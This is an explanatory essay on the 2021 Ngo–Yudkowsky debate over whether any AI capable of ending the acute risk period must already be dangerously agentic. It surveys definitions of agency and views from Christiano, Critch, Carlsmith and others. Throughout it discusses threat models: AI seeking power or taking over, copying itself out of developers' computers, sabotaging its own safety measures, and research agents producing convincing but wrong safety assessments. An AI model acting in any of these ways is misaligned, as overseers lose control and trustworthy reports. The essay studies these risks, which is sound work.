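# Whether the weakest AI able to do transformative work must already be dangerously agentic

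## The question and the argument behind it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, and ensuring it still does as it becomes more capable. Many researchers doubt that people can finish this work before someone builds an AI able to cause a global catastrophe, so they hope to have AI do much of it. Others think this plan is circular, because an AI good enough to help that much would itself need to be aligned first.

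Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated the point in a moderated online chat in September 2021. Ngo was unsure how hard alignment would be, while Yudkowsky thought it would be extremely difficult. Ngo suggested they consider using AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would take "extreme levels of alignment", and that it would make more sense to have the AI do something else first. He would rather run a superintelligence to engineer nanosystems, which are machines built at molecular scale. He called that lethally dangerous, but less dangerous than having an AI solve alignment, which he said would require it to write AI code and model human psychology "in tremendous detail". He thought both kinds of thinking were riskier than engineering.

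Ngo objected that alignment research looked more like solving intellectual problems than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world. He added that some problems are dangerous to solve because a mind that understands the domain well enough will also be able to find harmful strategies easily.

### The terms

Yudkowsky's reasoning starts from a forecast. He expected that once developers could build dangerously powerful AI, there would be at best three months to two years in which only a few actors had it and could choose to hold back. The *acute risk period* is the time during which some actor could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. A *pivotal act* is an action that ends this period by preventing anyone from building such an AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is a swarm of self-replicating nanosystems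 that melts every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He used it to indicate how much power such an act requires, and said that the act he had in mind was a different one that was easier to align.

According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the original definition of "pivotal act" covered actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and most people picked the term up from context. The dispute over dangerous AI depends on the narrower meaning.

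A system has *passive safety* if it is safe because it lacks the ability to do great harm, whatever its goals. A rock is safe in this way, and Yudkowsky told Ngo that he could build a very safe rock, if a rock could save the world. A *weak pivotal act* is a pivotal act that an AI could carry out while still too weak to be dangerous, and Yudkowsky says none exists.

*Outcome-directed search* means finding actions or plans by predicting their results and choosing those whose results score well. Much of this debate calls it "consequentialism", with no connection to the moral theory of that name. It doesn't require desires, self-awareness or a body, though the word "agentic" often suggests them. A chess program searches this way over board positions. The worry is about search over real-world events, including what people will do.

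### The argument in five steps

Neither man wrote the argument out as a list. Pieced together from the dialogue and from Yudkowsky's later writing, it runs:

1. Someone must carry out a task that ends the acute risk period.
2. Every task sufficient for that is beyond what people can do unaided.
3. The first AIs able to do such a task will use general outcome-directed search.
4. Such search is dangerous unless someone has aligned it.
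5. So the weakest AI able to do a sufficient task is already dangerous.

Premise 2 rests on a dilemma that Yudkowsky put to Ngo. If a plan is simple enough for people to find and follow, they could follow it now. If it is hard to find, the AI that found it had to understand many complicated things and steer accurately through them, and he thinks the danger lies in that ability.

The premise depends mostly on time, because a longer acute risk period would leave more room for people to act without AI. In the discussion of his essay *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI says that people could build advanced nanotechnology without AI, but too slowly. He quotes an unpublished 2017 draft in which he and a MIRI researcher estimated the chance that an organisation with $10 billion and first-rate leadership could reach a decisive level of nanotechnology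 without any advances in AI. They put it at 40% within 25 years and 15% within ten, and acknowledged that these figures were guesses.

People might also end the acute risk period by law. In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that monitoring every advanced AI project was not politically feasible at a level that would work. Yet he has since written a book with Nate Soares, the MIRI colleague who moderated the dialogue, and Bostrom reports that it urges nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. A ban that held would end the period without AI's help, so anyone who expects one to hold rejects premise 2. Someone who thinks a ban is unlikely, but the best chance available, can still accept the premise.

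Premise 3 is about the first AIs that current methods are likely to produce. When Ngo wrote in his summary that a capable AI "will need to" search in a general way, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs. Describing a safe design therefore doesn't refute the premise unless someone can build it before a more careless developer builds something else.

Premise 4 holds only for strong search. Yudkowsky calls a cat hunting a mouse a "baby consequentialist", and cats do not threaten civilisation. He also allowed that an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on domains like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. So premise 3 must establish that the search is strong as well as general, and how strong it must be depends on the task.

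### Where the opponents get off

Ngo mainly disputed premise 3. He thought training on questions and scientific data could produce AIs that understand the world much better than people do but have little of the machinery for pursuing large goals over long periods. He also complained that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default", though he agreed to argue within it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, rejects premise 1. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AIs can reduce the risk by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating the danger convincingly, and by consuming the "free energy", roughly the unclaimed resources and opportunities, that an unaligned AI might have used to grow. None of these has to be decisive alone. He also has doubts about premise 3, because he expects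 early systems to carry out impressive projects by training on small tasks with quick feedback and then combining those abilities in large collaborations. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch makes a related case for many acts spread across many people and institutions. He grants that this requires more coordination, but thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risk-taking.

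Shah (2022), an alignment researcher who summarised the dialogue in his newsletter, is closer to Yudkowsky's view. He is in "violent agreement" that high-impact plans require this sort of reasoning. He disagrees with premise 4, because he sees a real chance that the search will aim at a good enough goal without much alignment effort. He also thinks that partial precautions, such as having the AI state plans without executing them, raise the level of intelligence at which an AI would cause disaster, perhaps above the level a pivotal act requires.

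Dropping premise 1 does not defeat the argument. Many modest contributions must still together end the acute risk period, and Yudkowsky's question about a single AI also applies to the whole collection. Soares argued in his notes on the dialogue that a loop of AI and humans that keeps re-evaluating and replanning is still a plan, and that insofar as it works, it probably has the same worrying property. That seems right if the AI does most of the steering, but it is much less convincing if people and institutions steer and each AI supplies work they can use or discard.

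### Two thresholds

These objections concern the order in which an AI reaches two thresholds. The *usefulness threshold* for a task is the lowest capability at which an AI can do it. The *danger threshold* is the lowest capability at which an unaligned AI could cause a global catastrophe. Yudkowsky holds that, for any task that would end the acute risk period, an AI reaches the danger threshold no later than the usefulness threshold. His opponents expect it to reach the usefulness threshold first, leaving a range of capability in which people can use it to do the task safely.

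Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), calls that range the "sweet spot". AIs in it are capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to handle the alignment problem, but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. The danger threshold therefore depends partly on the world around the AI, and better computer security and monitoring raise it. The usefulness threshold can move too, because, as Ngo pointed out, people can fill the gaps in what a less general AI can do. Capability is also not really a single quantity. An AI might be superb at proofs and poor at manipulating people, and Ngo hoped training could produce that kind of unevenness.

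Christiano expects usefulness to come first because he thinks AIs will generate ideas, spot problems with them and propose changes on a small scale well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can do that, he thinks, they can also greatly accelerate alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that an AI able to cause a loss of control would probably also be able to do alignment research at the level of top human experts, since a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. This argument has a gap, because such an AI might take control first and do the research afterwards. The argument also doesn't show that expert-level research would be enough, and Carlsmith lists the possibility that it wouldn't be among the ways automating alignment research could fail.

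Bensinger, of MIRI, concedes that the weakest AI able to do real science could not carry out a pivotal act, but he expects developers to go quickly from there to far more powerful systems. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* he says that several things would have to go right together for AI to land near human scientific ability and stay there long enough for humanity to adapt. In 2021 Yudkowsky put the time spent near human level at less than five years. Christiano also expects little time between weak systems and very strong ones. How much a gap between the thresholds helps therefore depends on what people can do while AI is passing through it. Carlsmith is unsure this sweet spot will exist at all, "and especially not, for long", and he suggests that this is where the world should use whatever ability it has to slow AI down.

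### When the task is only transformative

How capable an AI must be to be useful depends on the task, so the weakest useful AI could be dangerous for one task but not for another. *Transformative work* changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution, whether or not it ends the acute risk period. Suppose AI made drug discovery and much of the rest of medicine ten times faster. Researchers would test each candidate drug before patients took it, and no rival would be trying to defeat the project. An AI might well be able to do this work while still too weak to threaten anyone.

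The cures would not end the acute risk period, however, because a careless developer could still build a catastrophic AI the following year. The same system could therefore be above the usefulness threshold for drug discovery, below the danger threshold, and far below what Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act requires. When he asked Ngo what one does with an intelligence "thus weakened", Ngo said he expected great wealth, useful scientific advances and a world that took advanced AI much more seriously. Whether that last effect would help end the acute risk period is part of the dispute over premise 1. Commercial success is weak evidence for either side, since Yudkowsky allowed that in some scenarios limited AI would master driving well before the serious trouble began.

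### From a chat to a research plan

Shah wrote in January 2022 that he wished the two men had spent longer on whether an unthreatening AI could do better alignment research, which seemed to him a major point of disagreement. That June, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He stated flatly that there are no weak pivotal acts, arguing that a system that is safe because it is weak does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. Christiano replied on 19 June, opening with nineteen points of agreement, including that there is a good chance powerful AI deliberately and irreversibly disempowers humanity.

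Ngo's suggestion has since become a plan. In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed aiming for a "minimum viable product" of alignment. Carlsmith, who adopted the idea, defines this product as AI that safely does every cognitive part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He used to ask how hard it would be for humans alone to align a superintelligence, and now thinks that was the wrong question. By his account, MIRI's leadership would instead hold AI back for a long time while researchers find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the enhanced humans. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies, by contrast, have in effect admitted they will have to hand safety work to AI once it can improve itself.

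*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls automating alignment research "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence. In the paper's version, developers use AI agents to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for each new generation of agents. They gradually automate more of the research and hand over primary responsibility once the agents outperform humans at all the relevant tasks. The paper argues that this could end in catastrophe even if no agent is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Much alignment research is hard to supervise, so the agents could produce compelling but badly wrong safety assessments, and developers could then unintentionally deploy a misaligned AI. This scenario doesn't depend on premise 3 or premise 4, because the research agents themselves need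 not be dangerous.

Anthropic expects that the systems that take on the first major autonomous alignment projects may be able to automate much of AI research and development. In 2025 it judged that the possibility of such models sabotaging their own safety measures or hiding dangerous capabilities was worth addressing soon, so it is not relying on passive safety.

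## What "dangerously agentic" can mean

Ngo suggested that AIs might understand the world better than people do while being much less agentic, but he added that "agentic" was "quite underspecified". People in this debate use the word for at least six properties, and a system can have some of them without the others. Whether the five-step argument works depends on which property each step is about.

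### Six properties

A system produces *steering plans* if carrying out the plans it outputs would push events towards a particular outcome. Yudkowsky kept returning to this property. When Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about the plans it outputs, Yudkowsky said that was like asking for "nonwet water". In his view the work is consequentialist, whatever kind of engine does it. His example was a faulty time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. If killing the programmers leads to more paperclips, the machine will emit outputs that kill them, although it has no mind and wants nothing. Soares likewise thought that a plan able to force history into a narrow range of outcomes is alarming regardless of its source.

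*Outcome-directed search* concerns what happens inside the system. In *AGI safety from first principles*, a 2020 series of essays, Ngo quotes a definition of this kind from Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Ngo calls this a promising start, but he doubts that anyone can say what a human brain explicitly represents. He also objects that the definition doesn't distinguish a human planner from gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that developers use to train neural networks. The definition also doesn't restrict what the search is about, so it covers both a program that searches for proofs and one that searches for ways to win an election.

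*Robustness to obstacles* means reaching the same outcome from many starting points and despite varied interference. An observer can judge it from behaviour alone. Yudkowsky gives the example of a blender, which doesn't have a goal of blending apples, however well it blends them. But if it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter and got hold of apples, and did so in several different houses, he would conclude that it probably had some consequentialism in it. Soares has since argued that AIs able to do long-horizon tasks, which involve many dependent steps and obstacles nobody can fully foresee, will have this property. Robustness alone doesn't show that something plans, though. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) cites Katja Grace's example of a fire, which brings about one type of outcome fairly robustly.

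*Lasting goals* are a system's own goals about the state of the world that persist beyond a single task. Ngo meant something close to this in the dialogue when he described agency as "large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long timeframes". His 2020 essays distinguish an agent's own goals from its design objectives, which are whatever its makers or its training selected it to do well. Insects sustain complex societies without having that as a goal. Ngo thought AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, was probably similar in that it was good at winning without understanding what winning was. An AI could even get rich on the stock market without knowing how its trades affect society. Success at a task therefore doesn't show that the system has the task as its goal.

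*Strategic power-seeking* has two parts. The first is strategic awareness, which means that a system understands its own situation, the people overseeing it and how power over the world is gained, and uses that knowledge when it plans. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could say, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The second part is a disposition to use this awareness to gain power that nobody meant the system to have, which even a system with complete strategic awareness could lack.

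The last property is *catastrophic capability*, the ability to cause a global catastrophe, whatever the system's goals. It doesn't require agency in any of the other senses. A program that designed a deadly pathogen for anyone who asked would have this capability, although a person would have to request the design and build the pathogen.

### Ngo's and Carlsmith's definitions

Ngo and Carlsmith each combine several of these properties. Ngo's 2020 list has six dimensions:

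- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects it.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects far away and far in the future.
- Coherence: it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best.
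- Flexibility: it adapts the plan as circumstances change.

Each of the six traits is a matter of degree, and Ngo doesn't claim that the list is precise or complete. He uses it to show the many ways an AI can be less than fully agentic. A physics model trained on third-person data might have a sophisticated picture of a world that doesn't include itself. A question-answering system might only plan which subproblem to work on next. A satnav is slightly consequentialist, because it reroutes drivers around traffic, while a calculator probably has none of the traits. The list also doesn't specify the AI's goals. Ngo points out that a highly agentic AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to humans might never try to gain influence.

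Carlsmith's combination consists of advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. It does *agentic planning* if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans that serve its objectives, or does something close enough that the same predictions apply. A system can meet all three conditions without long-term or constant objectives. A system that can only answer questions can also qualify as an agent.

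Carlsmith leaves power-seeking out of the definition and argues for it separately. In 2021 he thought it about 65% likely that people would be able to build systems with all three properties by 2070, but only about 5% likely that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power by then. He raised the second estimate to over 10% in 2022. He deliberately set the capability threshold low, so some systems that meet it might not be very threatening. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

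Computer scientists now use "agentic" in a more ordinary sense. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies it to persistent, autonomous, goal-directed systems that work in open environments, where they have no complete model of the task to determine what matters. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts a definition by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel based on complex, impactful, goal-directed action "with limited external control". Neither definition mentions seeking power. An AI could also pose the danger that worries Yudkowsky with very little autonomy, because it could produce steering plans even if it only wrote plans for people to follow. *Active Inference* (2026) argues more generally that autonomy and goal-directedness don't provide everything people want from a concept of agency.

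### Five cases

The table applies the six properties to five systems. The chess engine resembles AlphaZero, which looks ahead through possible moves. The theorem prover handles only formal mathematics and writes proofs for a computer to check. The protein-structure predictor resembles AlphaFold 2. The language model answers a single request for a business plan, and the software agent works for days on a programming project with access to a computer.

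| Property | Chess engine | Theorem prover | Protein-structure predictor | Language model writing a business plan | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering plans | Only for the game | No, it outputs proofs | No | Yes, if the plan is good | Yes, and it carries them out |
| Outcome-directed search | Yes, over board positions | Yes, over proof steps | None apparent | Unclear | Yes, at least in a weak form |
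| Robustness to obstacles | Yes, on the board | Yes, within mathematics | No | Little, unless someone keeps asking for revisions | Yes, within the task |
| Lasting goals | No | No | No | None needed | For the length of the task; unclear beyond it |
| Strategic power-seeking | No | No | No | Much of the knowledge; no motive needed | Much of the knowledge; motive disputed |
| Catastrophic capability | No | No | Not by itself | Depends on the model | Depends on the model and its access |

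A chess engine does a lot of outcome-directed search without being dangerous. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero as an agentic planner, but he says its predecessor AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. Yudkowsky agrees that AlphaGo is a consequentialist only about a very narrow thing.

Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about the theorem prover too. He told Ngo that human mathematics is "very much about goals", because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, but he thought it was plausibly much easier to build a superhuman prover that was not agentic. Carlsmith lists classifying proteins among the tasks that don't seem to require agentic planning or strategic awareness, "at least at current levels of performance".

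The definitions differ most over the business plan. Yudkowsky considers the plan consequentialist to the extent that it would work. Carlsmith doesn't count merely generating a plan as agentic planning, because the model doesn't choose its text by predicting its consequences and preferring them to others. But he allows that a language model might do something like planning internally to write its answer. People can't tell from the answer alone whether it did, so the entry in the table is "unclear".

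The software agent comes closest to having all of these properties. In a 2025 essay on when AIs would seek power, Carlsmith judged that existing agents could already plan, act on their plans, stick to them well enough and aim at outcomes, at least in weak forms. He was less sure whether they considered options such as escaping human control or cared about the future far enough ahead. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task has little reason to steal computing power, because it would have no time to use it. A task lasting several days gives it more time, but the agents that concern Carlsmith typically pursue real-world objectives for more than a month.

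### Where the argument changes meaning

Premise 3, about how the first sufficiently useful AIs will work, is most plausible as a claim about steering plans and search. Any system that does a task requiring a plan that works must produce a steering plan, and search is the obvious way to find one. Premise 4, that such search is dangerous by default, also seems to require lasting goals, power-seeking or catastrophic capability, since a chess engine searches for plans and poses no threat. Someone who means search when accepting premise 3 and power-seeking when accepting premise 4 has not shown that the useful AI is dangerous.

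Ngo made a version of this objection. He said that an AI that plans for hypothetical situations does consequentialist reasoning but isn't a consequentialist, because a consequentialist, as he used the term, must also use that reasoning to choose actions that achieve goals. He criticized Yudkowsky's claims about consequentialism for deferring too much to "one very high-level abstraction". Carlsmith is more sympathetic to the case for worry, but he names muddiness about these abstractions as one of his top candidates for how such arguments might mislead.

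Yudkowsky would deny that he changes the meaning, because his version of premise 4 doesn't rely on lasting goals or a wish for power. The paperclip time machine has neither. He told Ngo that a search is dangerous because of its "being strong and effective at all". Suppose an AI had to choose a plan for halting every AI project on Earth, and its criterion for choosing left out some of what people care about. The plan it chose could kill a great many people even if the AI had no lasting goals.

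This answers the charge of equivocation, but it makes premise 3 harder to establish. The search must now cover real events, including what people do, and be strong enough to produce catastrophic plans. If the AI only writes the plan, someone also has to carry it out. The search's criterion must also be a bad one, and Soares himself noted that the mathematics behind the claim that effective plans are coherent does not establish what those plans aim at.

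### How close together the properties lie

Defenders of the argument also reply that an AI with steering plans and search needs only a small change to have the rest. In Yudkowsky's analogy, a system trained to drive red cars very well can also drive blue ones, because the two skills have so much in common. He told Ngo that a system that only describes plans is "one line of outer shell command away" from one that executes them. As with premise 3, he meant what training produces by default, not every possible design.

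Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect planning and strategic awareness to turn up in capable systems:

- Many valuable tasks benefit from them. He gives this reason the most weight.
- The cheapest way to automate many jobs may be to train one general agent and then specialise it.
- Both can appear without anyone intending them. Training on large amounts of internet text, for instance, is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its situation.

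However, he thinks people have often been wrong when arguing that an AI will need some capability because humans use it for the same task. In 2020, Ngo thought that agency is a set of capabilities that training has to develop, and that it won't arise without selection for it.

How far a system is from being dangerously agentic depends on which property it lacks. Yudkowsky was right that a system that can write plans needs only a small addition to carry them out. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* credits foundation models, general-purpose models trained on broad data, with making it possible to combine persistence, autonomy, goal-directedness and work in open environments in a single system. But no comparable addition would make a chess engine dangerous, because it models only a board. Yudkowsky's reply is persuasive for systems that already model people, money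 and computers.

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith argues that even an AI with long-term aims will try to seize power only if that looks better to it than its best alternative. He compares it to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would have to lie, break into the payment system and then live on the run. Liking her job, disliking lying or fearing prison could each be enough to stop her.

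These restraints matter much less to an AI that could easily take over in many ways. It has little reason to fear failure, and it can probably find a route that its scruples allow. Carlsmith says much of the classic literature assumed a superintelligence in this position. The weakest AI able to do a useful task is less likely to have such easy options, so the inference from lasting goals to power-seeking is least reliable for the systems in dispute. Carlsmith also thinks people can probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from AIs that lack the dangerous combination, though he doesn't claim this would be enough to end the acute risk period.

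From here on, a *dangerously agentic* AI is one that does outcome-directed search over real-world events, has strategic awareness, and could cause a global catastrophe if nobody aligned it. This is close to Carlsmith's combination but requires greater capability. The definition includes AIs that only write plans for people to follow, because excluding them would settle the dispute about advisory systems in Ngo's favour by definition. It doesn't assume lasting goals or power-seeking, so the claim that a useful AI would have them needs a separate argument.

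## Tasks proposed to end the period of acute risk

Yudkowsky's claim that a useful AI must be dangerous applies only to tasks large enough to end the acute risk period. He thinks every proposal for doing such a task with a safe AI fails.

### Yudkowsky's test

In his June 2022 list, Yudkowsky writes that people keep asking him why developers don't use AI only for some safe-looking job. He says his answer is almost always one of two. Either the job takes powerful thinking that isn't passively safe or, more often, doing it wouldn't stop anyone else. If a job would work and people could manage it themselves, he tells them to go and do it now. So a proposed act can fail in three ways:

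- It is too weak, because it leaves other developers free to build a catastrophic AI.
- People could already do it, so there is no reason to wait for AI.
- It needs a dangerous AI.

A weak pivotal act would have to avoid all three. Yudkowsky says that nobody has found one, "and not for want of people looking", and that there is no reason why one should exist.

His main reason is that the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would try to stop them, so overcoming them takes something that people at that level couldn't have worked out themselves. The number of developers to stop also grows. He guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too, and that later ones will need an ever smaller share of the world's computing power. Having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments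 on Twitter might improve public debate, but it wouldn't stop Facebook's AI lab, and even a plan that did stop that lab wouldn't stop an open-source group a year later.

A single good counterexample would refute this argument, but a general claim about AI progress would not. One commenter pointed out that even if AI improves smoothly, it could become dangerous before it becomes useful. The commenter thought the best reply to Yudkowsky is to name an act that an AI could perform before it becomes dangerous.

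### Why he talks about burning GPUs

Yudkowsky thinks his GPU-melting nanosystems would be needlessly hard to align because they would have to find their targets in the complicated open world. He uses the example anyway because every pivotal act he knows of is outside the Overton window, the range of policies people can respectably advocate. If anyone is outraged, he can reply that he isn't proposing it and that it is "just a mild overestimate" of the power a pivotal act requires.

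Yudkowsky's example of destroying every GPU in the world has to mildly overestimate what the AI must do. If it were the smallest act that would work, it would also be the right one, and he couldn't disown it. If it were a gross overestimate, it wouldn't show how capable the AI must be. He uses the example to check alignment proposals, by asking how a technique could align a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail this test. He doesn't require perfect alignment, and would accept an AI that did the job with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

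Yudkowsky calls "burn all GPUs" a mild overestimate of the power needed, but nobody else can check how mild, because he doesn't name the act he would prefer in either the dialogue or the list. He says that act is easier to align, but that doesn't mean it needs a less capable AI. "Burn all GPUs" therefore reflects his judgement of how much power the task takes and isn't separate evidence for that judgement.

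### Monitoring every AI project

Near the end of their second conversation in 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky briefly discussed candidate tasks other than alignment research. Ngo suggested monitoring every project that might build advanced AI, closely enough that the US and China could plausibly work on a joint project without either worrying that the other was racing in secret. That would remove much of the pressure to hurry.

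Yudkowsky replied that this was politically infeasible, judging by how countries behave in history books. He thought any monitoring they would accept would fail once the know-how had spread. He added that the AI "isn't doing much work here" and asked why people shouldn't do it now if it was possible, though he warned that trying would backfire. Ngo, who had predicted that Yudkowsky would find his candidates too weak, suspected that they disagreed about geopolitics. He didn't consider geopolitics his strength and let the matter drop. They spent only a few minutes on it, so the exchange is weak evidence that monitoring would fail.

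Carlsmith suggests that the AI could do more, such as help develop monitoring mechanisms built into chips, trustworthy inspections that protect privacy, and cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects. The inspections offer the best answer to Yudkowsky's question about why people don't do this now. A human inspector who reads a rival's code learns its secrets, but an AI inspector might report only whether the rival had followed the rules. Governments that refuse inspections today might then risk less by accepting them.

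Most of this work is checking records and code against rules, which doesn't obviously require a dangerous AI. But inspectors can only go where governments let them, and neither Ngo nor Carlsmith explains how a safe AI would get the US and China to agree.

### Evidence that moves world leaders

Ngo also suggested arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger compelling enough to scare key decision-makers into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he called "just about the worst domain to try to align".

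That reply applies to an AI that chooses its words for their effect on a president, but not to one that only demonstrates what it can do. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it builds a fully general AI. The company can show these to neutral, influential outsiders who hadn't believed them possible, and the outsiders can then help bring in regulation. The AI doesn't need to be persuasive for this, or to have any abilities beyond those demonstrated.

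However, such evidence may be too weak. One of Critch's readers objected that most organisations aren't worried about the risk, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. A reader of Christiano's essay asked whether a convincing demonstration might also encourage everyone else to build more capable AI. Christiano hopes such demonstrations will help, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he doubts there will be a strong consensus about the danger before AI poses a meaningful existential risk every year. In 2019 he thought there was a 50% chance that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and COVID lowered his confidence.

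Evidence also can't end the period of acute risk on its own. Someone would have to act on it, such as by monitoring AI projects or stopping them, so its value depends on whether that action would work.

### Securing software and other defences

Carlsmith also proposes using AI for defense. AI could make the world's software much harder to break into, so a rogue AI would struggle to copy itself out of its developer's computers or take over other people's. He thinks security could improve radically if AI could formally verify enough code, which means proving mathematically that it meets its specification. Other AIs could watch for rogue activity and block attempts to manipulate people. In biology, AI could help with cheap rapid tests, disease surveillance and vaccines, which would make a pathogen less useful as a weapon.

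Much of this work takes programming and proof. An AI that can find flaws and repair them can also exploit them, so it wouldn't be harmless. But it could do the job without understanding politics or the people overseeing it, so it might not be dangerously agentic.

Making software more secure is too weak a task to pass Yudkowsky's test. It wouldn't stop a company from training a catastrophic AI on its own computers, or close every route out of them. In his usual illustration, the AI doesn't need a software flaw. It emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins.

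Better security raises the danger threshold, so it would still let people use somewhat more capable AI on the other proposed tasks. Carlsmith notes that AI may also become useful for different jobs at different times, and that it might be able to help with coordination before it can help with alignment research.

### Enhanced and emulated people

In a comment under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a defender of pivotal acts suggests using advanced AI to build whole-brain emulations, detailed computer simulations of particular people's brains. Thousands of very fast copies of the best human thinkers could then monitor AI projects around the world and intervene before anyone did something dangerous. The commenter wants acts that are less destructive than melting GPUs and easier to align.

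This act is gentler, but the proposal still assumes a powerful AI, one that can work out how to scan a brain in enough detail and how to run the result. The emulated people would also need the means to interfere with other people's projects. This example doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, because the AI that built the emulations could well be dangerous.

MIRI's leaders want people to try to enhance the intelligence of living humans, and that work can start without AI. Yudkowsky has summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment", rather than back off and find a clever theory. When someone asked how augmented people would solve alignment, he replied that they could solve it however they liked.

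Carlsmith thinks AI could also help with enhancement, but he expects it to take a while. A commenter on Christiano's essay guessed that even the easiest biological methods would take decades to start up. If Yudkowsky's two-year forecast is right, enhancement would be far too slow to end the acute risk period unless something else held AI back first.

### A standing defence

Critch would rather have a permanent defence than a single act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet is much more secure and a network of devices emits electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built parts of it. He quotes and agrees with Yudkowsky's argument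 that no weak pivotal act exists, and sees it as a reason not to want any single actor to attempt the whole change.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments, asking whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs would rewrite every system to be unhackable. He also asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how scary such things are, and that Critch's proposal was too vague for anyone to tell whether it was less scary.

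Other readers discussed the engineering. One argued that a system able to recognise rogue AI would have to be large, complicated and open to updates, so a superhuman hacker could probably break into it. The rogue AI might then disable the alarm, or move to computers that the pulses couldn't reach. Another reader insisted that people can already build effectively unhackable machines, but the machines this reader described had fixed code and very few inputs, so they would make poor detectors. The same reader wondered what would happen if an emitter in the US, which might in practice be a missile, fired at a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia.

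These problems suggest that the defence might need AI about as capable as the AI it guards against. Critch acknowledges that his example "needs a lot more details", and asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would be enough. One reviewer of Christiano's essay, who is closer to Yudkowsky on many points, also prefers the term "AI defense system" because it leaves open what form the system takes, but still thinks that building one requires a capable, aligned AI.

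Christiano hopes for an ongoing economic defence, in which aligned AIs use up the "free energy" before a rogue AI can. A commenter objected that people wouldn't let aligned AIs take every opportunity. They might not trust an AI to secure their nuclear weapons, improve itself without limit or release self-replicating machines into the biosphere, and a rogue AI wouldn't ask for permission. Carlsmith includes the same idea among his candidates but doubts that it is the best focus for safety efforts.

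### Objections to looking for one act

In many of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI lab gains overwhelming hard power and uses it for a limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano points out that the same power would let the lab dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a lab to take over in secret and how strongly governments would respond. Christiano admits that achieving such a policy through ordinary political influence would be historically unusual, but he still considers it much more likely than Yudkowsky considers humanity's survival.

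In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch argues that a lab does harm merely by planning to shut down its competitors. It has to hire people who will treat the rest of the world as an adversary, so other institutions won't want to work with it and its own staff will distrust one another. When employees move elsewhere, rival labs learn of the plan, fear an attack and take more risks to get ahead. If the lab obtains a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can intervene.

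Critch wants humanity to have shutdown tools that can destroy hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AI has leaked onto the internet, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

The commenter who proposed emulations replied that a plan can be "safer" in two senses: it is less likely to cause a disaster itself, or it makes disaster from any cause less likely. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm the tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a careful lab that renounces pivotal acts might do no damage itself, but a careless lab could then destroy the world. This is a fair answer to Critch if a pivotal act is necessary. Critch argues about what labs should intend, and doesn't establish that a gentler approach would be enough.

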